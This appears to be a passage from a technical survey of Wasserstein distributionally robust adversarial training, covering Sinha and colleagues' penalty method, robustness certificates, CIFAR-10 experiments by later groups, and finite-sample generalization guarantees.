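Sinha and colleagues fix λ and stop asking for a particular ε. The term λε² is then a constant, which the learner can ignore, and the training problem becomes

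min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where φ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) = max over δ of [ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) − λ‖δ‖₂²].

Call φ the penalized loss. A lower λ makes distance cheaper and the adversary stronger.

Suppose the loss ℓ is L-smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The adversary maximizes h(x) = ℓ(x) − λ‖x − xᵢ‖₂². A Taylor bound shows that h has a single peak when λ > L/2.

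1. Because the loss is L-smooth, ℓ(x′) ≤ ℓ(x) + g·(x′ − x) + (L/2)‖x′ − x‖₂² for any two inputs x and x′, where g is the gradient of the loss at x.
2. Expanding the square gives ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂² = ‖x − xᵢ‖₂² + 2(x − xᵢ)·(x′ − x) + ‖x′ − x‖₂².
3. Subtracting λ times the second line from the first gives h(x′) ≤ h(x) + ∇h(x)·(x′ − x) − (λ − L/2)‖x′ − x‖₂².

If λ > L/2, then h is strongly concave, meaning that it lies below each of its tangent planes by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. It therefore has a single peak, and with a suitable step size, gradient ascent reduces its distance from the peak by a constant factor at every step. The paper gives the threshold as L instead of L/2 because it allows any transport cost with a curvature of at least 1, and the squared distance has a curvature of 2. A fixed radius does not make the objective strongly concave, because a limit on ‖δ‖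 adds no curvature inside the ball.

Take the loss x² for a single number x. Here L = 2, so the threshold is λ = 1. Let the original input be 1, where the loss is 1. For λ above the threshold, setting the derivative of x² − λ(x − 1)² to zero gives x = λ/(λ − 1), and the penalized loss there is also λ/(λ − 1). At λ = 3 the adversary moves the input to 1.5, where the loss is 2.25 and the penalty is 0.75, so the penalized loss is 1.5. The adversary moves the input to 2 at λ = 2 and to 11 at λ = 1.1.

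At λ = 1 the expression is 2x − 1, which has no maximum. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.5x² + x − 0.5, which curves upwards, so if x must stay between −6 and 3, the largest value is at one of the ends. The expression equals 7 at x = 3 and 11.5 at x = −6, so the worst attack is at −6, but gradient ascent from x = 1 climbs to 3 and stops there.

### Training on the perturbed inputs

Algorithm 1 of Sinha and colleagues repeats three steps:

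1. Draw a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Starting from xᵢ, climb h by gradient ascent to a point x̂ near its peak.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the loss ℓ(x̂, yᵢ; θ), treating x̂ as fixed.

The best x̂ depends on θ, but step 3 can ignore this because h is flat at its peak, where a small shift in x̂ changes h only to second order. The gradient of φ with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ at the perturbed input. For the loss θx² with original input 1 and λ = 2, the penalized loss is 2θ/(2 − θ), whose slope at θ = 1 is 4. The peak is then at x̂ = 2, where the slope of θx² with respect to θ is also x̂² = 4, compared with 1 at the original input.

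This is a form of Danskin's theorem. Strong concavity supplies the conditions that were missing in ordinary adversarial training. It also limits how far the peak can move when θ changes. This limit loosens as λ falls towards the threshold, where the penalized loss can become very sensitive to θ.

After T steps, the average squared length of the objective's gradient is at most a constant times 1/√T, plus a term proportional to the error left in step 2. That error neither shrinks nor accumulates as T grows. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same 1/√T rate on smooth nonconvex losses. Halving the bound on the typical gradient length takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem shows that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best θ. A revised version of the paper raised the constant slightly and added the condition that T be large enough. In practice,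 training took 5 to 10 times as long as empirical risk minimization, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

### The certificate

For any λ, the duality formula gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball. This also holds when the ball surrounds the true data distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Replacing the true average of φ with its average over the training data adds only a statistical error. With high probability, for all θ, ε and λ at once,

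worst expected loss within ε of the true distribution ≤ λε² + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + (an error of order 1/√n).

A learner can compute everything on the right-hand side except the error term from the training data, and Sinha and colleagues call this bound a certificate of robustness. The argument doesn't need a ball around the training data large enough to contain the true distribution, which is an advantage when the inputs have many dimensions.

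The certificate is tightest at the radius that the adversary actually used. Let ε̂² be the average squared distance between the original inputs and the perturbed ones. The penalized loss is the loss at the perturbed inputs minus λε̂², on average, so adding λε̂² back gives

λε̂² + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) = average loss at the perturbed inputs.

The perturbed inputs form a distribution within ε̂ of the training data. On those data, the adversary can therefore cause a loss equal to the bound, so no smaller bound is possible.

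The certificate is a straight line in ε², and the true worst loss is a concave function of ε² that touches the line at ε̂², so the certificate can exceed the true worst loss at other radii. In the example with loss x² and λ = 2, the adversary moves by 1, so ε̂ = 1. The certificate is 2ε² + 2 and the true worst loss is (1 + ε)².

| ε | Certificate | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
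| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |

After training, one can compute certificates for several values of λ and use the lowest at each radius, as long as λ stays above the threshold. Below the threshold, gradient ascent may not reach the true φ, so the computed value may be too low to be a bound.

The statistical error is the weak part of the guarantee. It depends on covering numbers, which are the numbers of models needed to approximate every model in the class. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these can be prohibitively large for deep networks and that the bound may be too loose for security-critical uses. They leave the error term out of their plots. As an alternative, they apply the duality formula directly to labelled test examples. The average of φ over those examples, plus λε², is an upper bound on their worst average loss, with no statistical error. This bound also holds against the pointwise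 adversary that moves each test input by up to ε in Euclidean distance.

Even then, the certificate limits a loss and not the number of errors. Under cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. A certified average loss of 0.1 thus allows an error rate of up to 14%. Nor does a lower worst-case loss always mean fewer errors. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss matches ranking them by robust accuracy only for losses that are essentially the error count. (The loss must be a positive multiple of that count, plus an offset that may depend on the label.)

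*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, 2018), from the same year, gives a different certificate that bounds errors directly. It presents a network trained on MNIST whose test error is at most 35% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1. The certificate comes from a semidefinite relaxation, an easier convex problem whose optimum is an upper bound on what the attacker can achieve.

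### The experiments of 2018

Sinha and colleagues first tried their method on points in the plane, labelled by whether they were inside or outside a circle of radius √2. They removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap. About 70% of the remaining points were inside, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap. They trained very small networks with λ = 2, using either ReLUs or exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the corner of the ReLU with a smooth curve. Their method pushed the boundary further out than ordinary training or the fast gradient method did, with both ReLUs and ELUs. The boundary was nearly a circle with ELUs, for which the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data, but still lopsided with ReLUs. The certificate was almost tight near ε̂.

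On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with ELUs, setting λ to about 0.37, or 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). For comparison, they trained networks against one-step and multi-step attacks with a Euclidean limit of ε̂, so that all the adversaries had similar strength. Every network classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly.

They then attacked the networks with 15 steps of projected gradient descent, at Euclidean radii up to about 2.3 and ℓ∞ radii up to 0.2. All the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the network trained with the penalty method made the fewest under both kinds of attack. The paper shows these error rates only as curves.

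A second measurement helps to explain the result. For a given penalty weight λ, the average squared distance an attacker moved the test inputs was orders of magnitude smaller on the network from the penalty method than on the others. Its loss therefore has small gradients near the data. Sinha and colleagues think this is how the method defends against gradient attacks. But small gradients can also keep such attacks from finding a harmful perturbation, so this measurement alone doesn't prove robustness. Sinha and colleagues also increased the perturbation of single digits until each network made a mistake. On the network from the penalty method, the altered digits tended to look like the wrong label to a person too, more consistently than on the other networks.

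In the last experiment, a reinforcement learning agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It learned a table of the long-run value of each action in each state. In the robust version, an adversary shifted each new state towards a lower reward, subject to a penalty that grew with the distance. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics by doubling the pole's mass, halving its length or making gravity five times as strong. Episodes were capped at 400 steps, and the results table gives their average length over 1,000 trials.

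| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In three easier environments, both agents reached 400 steps every time. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the perturbations made it explore more. These are the largest gains in the paper, and they came under changes in physics that the adversary had not modelled directly. The robust agent was compared only with an agent trained without an adversary. A fixed radius for the fast gradient method has no clear counterpart here, because the size of the Wasserstein ball changes with the agent's policy.

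### Smoothness and the size of the radius

The guarantees require λ to be above the threshold, which limits the radius. Replacing ReLUs with smooth units does not remove this limit. A smooth network can approximate the 3-SAT network arbitrarily closely by rounding its corners more sharply, but L then grows without bound. The λ needed to make the inner problem easy grows with L, and becomes so large that the adversary hardly moves the data.

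For a trained network, L is also hard to know. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the second derivatives of the loss at each training point, but this tests concavity only at that point, not along the whole path to the perturbed input. On MNIST with λ ≈ 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data, so even the main experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. When they halved λ, which allows larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10% of the data and the differences between the training methods became less clear. They describe their method at these larger radii as a heuristic like the others. The revised version adds bounds on the smoothness of networks. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, by Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), still listed strong smoothness assumptions and difficult optimization problems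 as reasons why such certificates often did not scale to large data sets and modern networks.

Because no formula converts ε into λ, a user who wants protection at a given radius has to train with some λ, measure the resulting ε̂ and try another λ if ε̂ is too small. The revised version cites later work by Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang that efficiently solves the fixed-radius problem for affine models.

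### ℓ∞ attacks and the comparison by Staib and Jegelka

Unlike the squared Euclidean distance, the squared ℓ∞ norm does not curve in every direction. For two pixels, the squared ℓ∞ norm of (1, t) is 1 for every t between −1 and 1. Subtracting a multiple of it cannot cancel any upward curvature of the loss in the direction of t, so the inner problem may be non-concave no matter how large λ is.

Gradient ascent also works badly with this penalty, because at each step the penalty usually pulls back only the pixel that has changed most. The loss has its own gradient, which can change every pixel at once, so Staib and Jegelka aren't quite right to conclude that k steps update only about k pixels. Sinha and colleagues instead alternate a gradient step on the loss with a step that caps every change at a common limit, which they calculate by sorting the changes by size. This resembles the clipping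 in projected gradient descent, except that they recalculate the limit each time. They offer the method as a heuristic, without the convergence guarantee.

They also compared their Euclidean version with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. When the training adversaries were weak, the methods performed about equally well. With stronger training adversaries, the penalty method did better on clean digits and against small attacks but worse against large attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones.

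Staib and Jegelka's comparison, in which the penalty method lagged behind ordinary adversarial training, mostly concerns large attacks. They trained with a radius of 0.1, and changing each of the 784 pixels by that amount gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, almost a third of the length of an average digit. Of the nine values of λ they tried, from 0.0001 to 1, the best was 0.001. This is about 370 times smaller than the value Sinha and colleagues used, which already failed the concavity condition for 2% of the data, so the method was very probably a heuristic without its guarantees here. A version with the ℓ∞ norm also did poorly.

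The networks also differed in activation function and optimizer. For the penalty method, Staib and Jegelka used ELUs, as the method's inventors recommend, and the Adam optimizer, which they chose for stability. All the other networks used ReLUs and plain stochastic gradient descent. These choices may explain some of the gap, but no run in the experiment separates their effect from that of the penalty. Sinha and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking when they trained the competing networks under a Euclidean limit equal to the radius their own method had reached.

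## Distributional adversaries for larger networks

After the early experiments on MNIST, other researchers tried distributional adversaries on much larger networks, mostly with CIFAR-10 images. Several of their networks beat the pointwise baselines by 0.5 to 7 percentage points under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the ambiguity set.

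### A learned price for distance

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty on the largest divergence between the network's predictions for an image and for a perturbed version of it. MART weights this penalty more heavily when the network assigns a low probability to the image's correct label. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) expresses TRADES, MART and ordinary adversarial training as one Wasserstein distributionally robust problem.

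They give the adversary two copies of each image and make it infinitely expensive to move the second copy or change the label. A loss g can then compare the perturbed image x′ with the original. By the duality formula, the worst expected loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of [g(x′, xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) − λc(x′, xᵢ)] },

where c is the transport cost. Suppose that c equals the distance for moves of up to ε and is infinite for longer ones. No allowed move costs more than ε, so λε − λc is never negative and the best λ is 0. The adversary then maximizes g separately within ε of each image, which is the pointwise method.

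For their new methods, Bui and colleagues made long moves expensive instead of impossible. Beyond ε, the cost rises by 1/τ per unit of distance, for a small τ. Training repeats three steps:

1. Perturb a batch by gradient ascent on g − λc, without projecting back into the ball.
2. Raise λ if the average cost in the batch exceeds ε, and lower it otherwise.
3. Take an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch.

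The penalty method keeps λ fixed, but here λ depends on how far the other images have moved, so the images share a budget. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for AutoAttack.

| Network and loss | Clean, pointwise | Clean, distributional | AutoAttack, pointwise | AutoAttack, distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 86.4 | 86.4 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
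| ResNet, TRADES | 80.8 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| ResNet, MART | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| WideResNet, cross-entropy | 84.9 | 84.6 | 52.1 | 53.0 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 85.7 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The ResNet scores under AutoAttack come from only 1,000 images, which gives each a standard error of about 1.6 points. The WideResNet scores use all 10,000 images and are more reliable, but the WideResNet gains are below one point.

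The advantage looks much larger when the attack exceeds the training radius. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.3 and an attack radius of 0.4, TRADES classified 0.6% of the digits correctly and its distributional version 94.5%. However, these attacks all used projected gradient descent, and the training adversary may have moved digits further than 0.3.

By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the distributional adversary's average perturbation had an ℓ∞ norm of 0.034, above its limit of ε = 0.031. If the cost is the ℓ∞ distance, as in the attacks, and τ has its recommended value, a perturbation of this size has a transport cost of about 0.2. This is six times the average cost the Wasserstein ball allows, so the adversary was not solving the stated problem. As a control, Bui and colleagues trained the pointwise method with a radius of 0.034. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent at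 8/255 rose from 46.0% to 46.7%, while the distributional method reached 48.9%. The larger radius explains only a small part of the gain. Both methods took ten attack steps per batch, so extra steps don't explain the rest.

Clean accuracy also matters in such comparisons, because it can be traded for robustness. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) reran the distributional cross-entropy method with Bui and colleagues' code and got 81.7% on clean images and 48.4% under AutoAttack, instead of 86.4% and 44.8%. Both differences are larger than the method's 2.3-point advantage over its pointwise baseline. Birrell and Ebrahimi's own adversary reweights the images as well as moving them. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 51.8% and left clean accuracy at 80.8%, but they took the TRADES score from Bui and colleagues instead of retraining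 that network.

### The worst-case loss at a small radius

Every attack in these tests was pointwise, even though the training adversary was distributional. In 2023, Bai, He and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built attacks that share a budget among the test images. They started from the derivative of the worst-case loss at radius zero. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image i, let p be greater than 1, and define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then for small ε,

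worst expected loss ≈ average loss + εG, where G = ((1/n) Σᵢ (‖gᵢ‖*)^q)^(1/q).

The formula follows from the dual-norm identity and Hölder's inequality.

1. A short move δᵢ raises the loss of image i by at most about ‖gᵢ‖* ‖δᵢ‖.
2. By Hölder's inequality, the average of these products is at most G times the p-th power mean of the distances. The budget limits that mean to ε, so the average loss rises by at most about εG.
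3. The adversary reaches this bound by moving image i in its worst direction by ε(‖gᵢ‖*/G)^(q−1). This is the same division of the budget as in Staib and Jegelka's fast algorithm.
4. The linear approximation fails for long moves, but they contribute little. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, moves longer than r add at most Lεᵖ/r^(p−1), which shrinks faster than ε because p > 1.

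At p = ∞, G is the mean of the gradient norms, and at p = 2 it is their root mean square, which exceeds the mean unless all the norms are equal.

The attack repeats step 3 with small moves and scales them back whenever they exceed the shared budget. With cross-entropy, it uses much of the budget on images that the network already misclassifies, since their loss can still rise. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss based on the gap between the network's two highest scores and made it constant on misclassified images, so that the attack uses no budget on them. They tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack. Under the distributional attack with p = 2, it was 61.3% with cross-entropy and 45.5% with the new loss.

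An exact distributional adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, so the 61.3% reflects a poor choice of loss. The same problem may have weakened Staib and Jegelka's training, where the adversary also maximized the training loss and could use its budget on digits that the network already misclassified.

The derivative also gives a quick estimate of accuracy under attack. Let A be the clean accuracy, V the average loss and W the average loss on misclassified images. If an attack raises the average loss only by turning correct images into typical misclassified ones, accuracy falls to about

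A × (W − V − εG)/(W − V).

Computing such estimates took at most one or two seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack took between 3 and 40 minutes. Bai and colleagues derived the formula as a lower bound for small radii. At a radius of 8/255, it exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks, so it is not a certificate.

### Fine-tuning networks that are already robust

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, by the same four researchers, turns the attack into a training method. It keeps the structure of TRADES but lets the adversary choose a distribution from a Wasserstein ball with p = 2. The adversary maximizes the loss that ignores misclassified images, and training then minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed batch.

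Because G depends on the whole training set, the algorithm estimates it from a random tenth of the images before each batch. A batch with value G_B gets the radius εG_B/G, so batches with steeper losses get a larger radius. The researchers fine-tuned five WideResNets from RobustBench for up to 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with both attacks at 8/255.

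| Data used in the original training | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (the original TRADES network) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (a newer network) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
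| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Distributional accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell for all five networks. Pointwise accuracy rose only for the two trained without extra data. The researchers expect that the other three would need fine-tuning on their larger data sets, or training from scratch against both adversaries.

The distributional gains may be partly specific to the attack, because the test used the same kind of 20-step attack as the training. This attack is also fairly weak. The TRADES network scores 57.1% under the attack's pointwise version, but Bui and colleagues list 53.1% under AutoAttack. The two pointwise gains could come from the additional training itself. Fine-tuning the networks against a pointwise adversary for the same length of time would test this.

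### Perturbations from a convex function

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, returned to the penalty method, but with λ too low for the adversary's problem to have a single peak. Their remedy for poor local peaks relies on a property of the best destinations, which we can see by expanding the square:

max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖₂²] = 2λψ(x) − λ‖x‖₂²,
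where ψ(x) = max over z of [z·x + ℓ(z)/(2λ) − ‖z‖₂²/2].

For each fixed z, the last bracket is linear in x, so ψ is a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex. If a single z attains the maximum, that z is the gradient of ψ at x. The best perturbation therefore moves every input x to the gradient of the same convex function at x. For the loss x² with λ = 3, the adversary moves x to 1.5x, which is the gradient of 0.75x².

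Brenier's theorem, from 1991, shows that the way of moving one continuous distribution onto another that minimizes squared distance has the same form. In both cases, no exchange of destinations can reduce the total squared distance. Otherwise, the adversary could make that exchange and cause the same losses with a smaller total. Gradient ascent can violate this condition. In an example with two points in the plane, it moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). Exchanging the destinations lowers the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0.

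Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried two repairs. One lets each image in a batch move to the best destination found for any other image, then continues the ascent from there. The other trains a second network whose output is convex in its input, and uses the gradient of that output as the perturbed image. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then for 50 more with each method. The AutoAttack radius was 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

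| Training adversary | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time relative to pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 90.1 | 50.3 | 1 |
| Penalty, gradient ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 2.0 |
| Penalty, shared destinations | 91.4 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
| Penalty, unconstrained network | 89.5 | 44.3 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 6.1 |

The unconstrained network took longest to train and did worst, so training time alone doesn't explain the ranking. Taking 50 adversary steps per batch instead of 20 did raise the convex network's score slightly, to 58.8%.

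But convexity probably isn't the main reason for the gain. Two photographs whose 3,072 pixel values differ by 0.1 on average are at least 5.5 apart. If neither moves by more than 0.5, exchanging their destinations would lengthen the moves. Gradient ascent should rarely move an image further than that, because at λ = 30 a move of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 7.5 and must raise the loss by at least that much to be worthwhile. So the ordinary adversary already meets the condition for almost all pairs of images.

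The condition also applies only to points with the same loss function, and in classification the loss depends on the label. An adversary may gain by moving two images with different labels past each other, which no single convex function allows. The paper's parameter counts suggest that its convex network receives the pixels but not the label.

The adversary's capacity had a large effect on the classifier's accuracy. The rank of one matrix in the convex network limits the number of directions in which the adversary can easily move an image. When that rank rose from 16 to 512, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 47.6% to 58.1%. Pointwise training scored 53.4%, so a low-rank convex adversary did worse than the baseline. That baseline is modest, since the public networks that Bai and colleagues tested averaged 75.8% under AutoAttack at the same radius, though many are larger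 or had extra data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim for a state-of-the-art training pipeline, and their gain may be smaller in a stronger one.

Their control experiment suits the theory better, because the adversary chooses only the mass and length of a pole on a cart, and there are no labels. Episodes were capped at 1,000 steps. In the original environment, the agent trained against the convex network balanced the pole for 829 steps on average, compared with 345 for pointwise training and 186 for ordinary training. The averages were 725, 286 and 179 with a heavier pole, and 473, 244 and 158 with stronger gravity. The convex network's advantage over pointwise training is about as large in the original environment as in the harder ones, so much of it may come from better learning in general. The published standard errors measure variation between episodes, not between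 training runs.

### A bound for learning from prompts

For language models, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a theorem instead of a training method. It concerns in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. The model is a transformer with one layer of linear attention, and each task is a linear regression with its own weight vector. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball with p = 2 around the distribution of these weight vectors. For d input features, attention heads of dimension m and N examples in the prompt, they proved that with high probability

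worst expected loss ≤ ordinary expected loss + C₁ε√(d/m) + C₂ε²/√N + (a term of order 1/N).

According to the bound, a model with four times the head dimension can tolerate about twice the radius. In simulations, the tolerable radius grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters qualitatively supported the prediction, but only for models that could learn from examples.

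The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that larger models have a lower worst-case loss. The trained model predicts by ridge regression, and the formula for its predictions doesn't contain m. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate bound on how sensitive the loss is to a change of task.

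## What a low worst-case training loss says about errors on new data

Robust training produces a low worst-case loss on n training points, but a user wants few errors on new inputs, possibly under attack. Connecting the two takes two inferences. The first is from the loss on the training points to the loss on the population, meaning the distribution that both training and new data come from. The second is from the population loss to the number of errors.

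### The triangle argument

Staib and Jegelka hoped to use the triangle inequality to extend robustness guarantees from the training data to the population. Suppose the population lies within a Wasserstein distance ε₁ of the training data, and we want protection against every distribution within ε₂ of the population. All of these distributions lie within ε₁ + ε₂ of the training data.

1. Any such distribution is at most ε₁ + ε₂ away from the training data.
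2. The ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the training data therefore contains it, so its expected loss is at most the worst-case training loss at that radius.
3. A pointwise adversary who moves each new input by up to ε₂ produces one of these distributions, so the same bound applies to a pointwise attack.

The argument is valid if ε₁ bounds the distance. Staib and Jegelka add that a large enough sample brings this distance below any given radius, but this can fail when p = ∞. Suppose half of the population is at 0 and half at 10, and a sample of 100 has 51 points at 0. One hundredth of the mass then has to move 10 units, so W₁ is 0.1, W₂ is 1 and W∞ is 10. More data make W₁ and W₂ smaller, but W∞ stays at 10 unless the sample splits exactly in half. The argument can therefore fail for adversarial training, which corresponds to p = ∞.

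Labels cause a similar problem at every p. If no mass may change its label, the distance between two distributions with different label proportions is infinite. When two labels are equally common, a sample of 1,000 contains exactly 500 of each only 2.5% of the time. One remedy is to make the distance between points with different labels finite, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues did for linear classifiers.

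### Sixty thousand images of 784 pixels

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the first guarantee for Wasserstein DRO, using a ball large enough to contain the population distribution with high probability. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains that this is impractical because, in d > 2 dimensions, the radius shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality.

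MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, and 60,000^(−1/784) is 0.986. If the rate held exactly, all 60,000 images would give a radius 1.4% smaller than a single image would. Halving the radius would take 2^784, or about 10^236, times as many images.

A rate omits the constant factor, but we can bound the distance itself in a simple case. Let each of the 784 pixels be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the ℓ∞ norm. The images within 0.49 of a given training image lie in a cube of side 0.98, whose volume is 0.98^784, or about 1.3 × 10^−7. All 60,000 cubes together cover less than 1% of the possible images. More than 99% of the population is therefore further than 0.49 from every training image, so ε₁ must be at least 0.48. An attack of radius 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so training at ε₁ + ε₂ would be useless for almost any ε₂.

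Real digits occupy far less of the space than this. If they behaved like a ten-dimensional set, the factor for 60,000 images would be 0.33 instead of 0.986, and halving the radius would take about a thousand times as many images.

### Bounds that do not cover the population

A ball that contains the population guards against far more than a learner needs, because only the losses of the models under consideration matter. The distance W₁ between two distributions is the largest difference in average value that any function with slope at most 1 can have between them. One such function is the distance to the nearest training image, which averages zero on the training data and at least 0.48 on the uniform images above, but no learner would use it as a loss.

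Over 60,000 uniform images, the average of a single pixel is typically off by 0.29/√60,000 ≈ 0.0012, and the largest error among the 784 pixels is about 0.004. By the dual-norm identity, the average of a linear function w·x is then off by at most 0.004‖w‖₁, for every w at once. If pixels can move freely, an adversary confined to a W₁ ball of radius 0.004 can shift the average by exactly 0.004‖w‖₁. This radius is less than a hundredth of the one needed to cover the population.

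Gao proved a general result of this kind. For p between 1 and 2 and a radius proportional to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all θ at once:

expected loss on the population ≤ worst expected loss over the ball + (an error of order 1/n).

The proof relies on the variation of the loss, which is its steepest slope for p = 1 and the quantity G in Bai and colleagues' small-radius formula for p = 2. The radius times the variation is roughly the penalty the adversary adds to the average training loss. Gao showed that the variation also limits how far the training average can be from the true average, so the penalty grows with the error it must cover. The result requires losses of bounded slope for p = 1, smooth losses for p = 2, and conditions on the population. Earlier results with this rate held only for special cases, such as linear models, or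 in the limit of infinite n.

Later work weakened these conditions. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the error term, so the robust training loss is itself an upper bound with high probability. It also covered some distribution changes between training and testing. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extended exact bounds to arbitrary transport costs and to networks with nonsmooth activations.

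### A radius that stays fixed

Gao's shrinking radius suits sampling error, but not an attacker whose reach stays the same. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, therefore keep the radius fixed. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that a class of models can reach on the training data with the lowest it can reach on the population. If every loss lies between 0 and β, then for any t > 0

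probability that the population value is higher by 2Dₙ + t or more ≤ exp(−2nt²/β²),

and the same bound holds in the other direction. Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the class of losses. With n = 60,000, β = 1 and t = 0.01, the right-hand side is e^(−12), about six in a million. The difficulty is therefore all in Dₙ. It goes to zero under suitable assumptions, but for a deep network it may still be large at realistic n, as with the covering numbers that loosened the certificate of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi.

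Birrell and Shen assume all the losses share a bound on their slope. Their theorems cover the soft limits of Bui and colleagues and, for classification, the reweighting adversary of Birrell and Ebrahimi. They also prove that, with high probability, a model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the population.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves central limit theorems for an idealized version of the problem. The learner may use any classifier, and the loss is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A transport cost such as (distance/ε)ᵖ, with p > 1, penalizes the adversary's changes to the data. For large n, the lowest worst-case training loss then has an approximately normal distribution across samples, with a spread of order 1/√n. This result requires the dual problem to have a unique solution, and Kim and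 Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes under conditions on the classes' distributions.

The worst-case training loss can be almost the same across training sets and still be too low, because it varies around its expected value, which can be below the population value but never above it. For any fixed classifier, the loss is correct on average, but choosing the best classifier for each sample lowers it. A second theorem removes this bias by adding smooth random noise to the data, so it applies to noisy inputs.

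Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the learned classifier is on the population than the best possible one. In three or more dimensions their bound falls only as n^(−1/d), so the curse of dimensionality returns when the learner may use any classifier.

The results do not cover the hard limit used in ordinary adversarial training, where tiny changes in the data can have large effects. In the earlier example with inputs at 0.05 and −0.05, one for each label, the adversary can bring the two together at ε = 0.05, so the lowest possible error is 50%. If the first input is 0.051, the two cannot meet and a perfect classifier exists. Kim and Kwon give an example with three classes where an arbitrarily small shift reduces the lowest possible error from 2/3 to 1/3.

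### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a model's error under attack keeps falling on the training data while it rises on test data. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that this is more severe than ordinary overfitting. They argue that a larger radius in adversarial training would not prevent it, because W∞ balls need very large radii to protect against sampling error and do not account for wrong labels.

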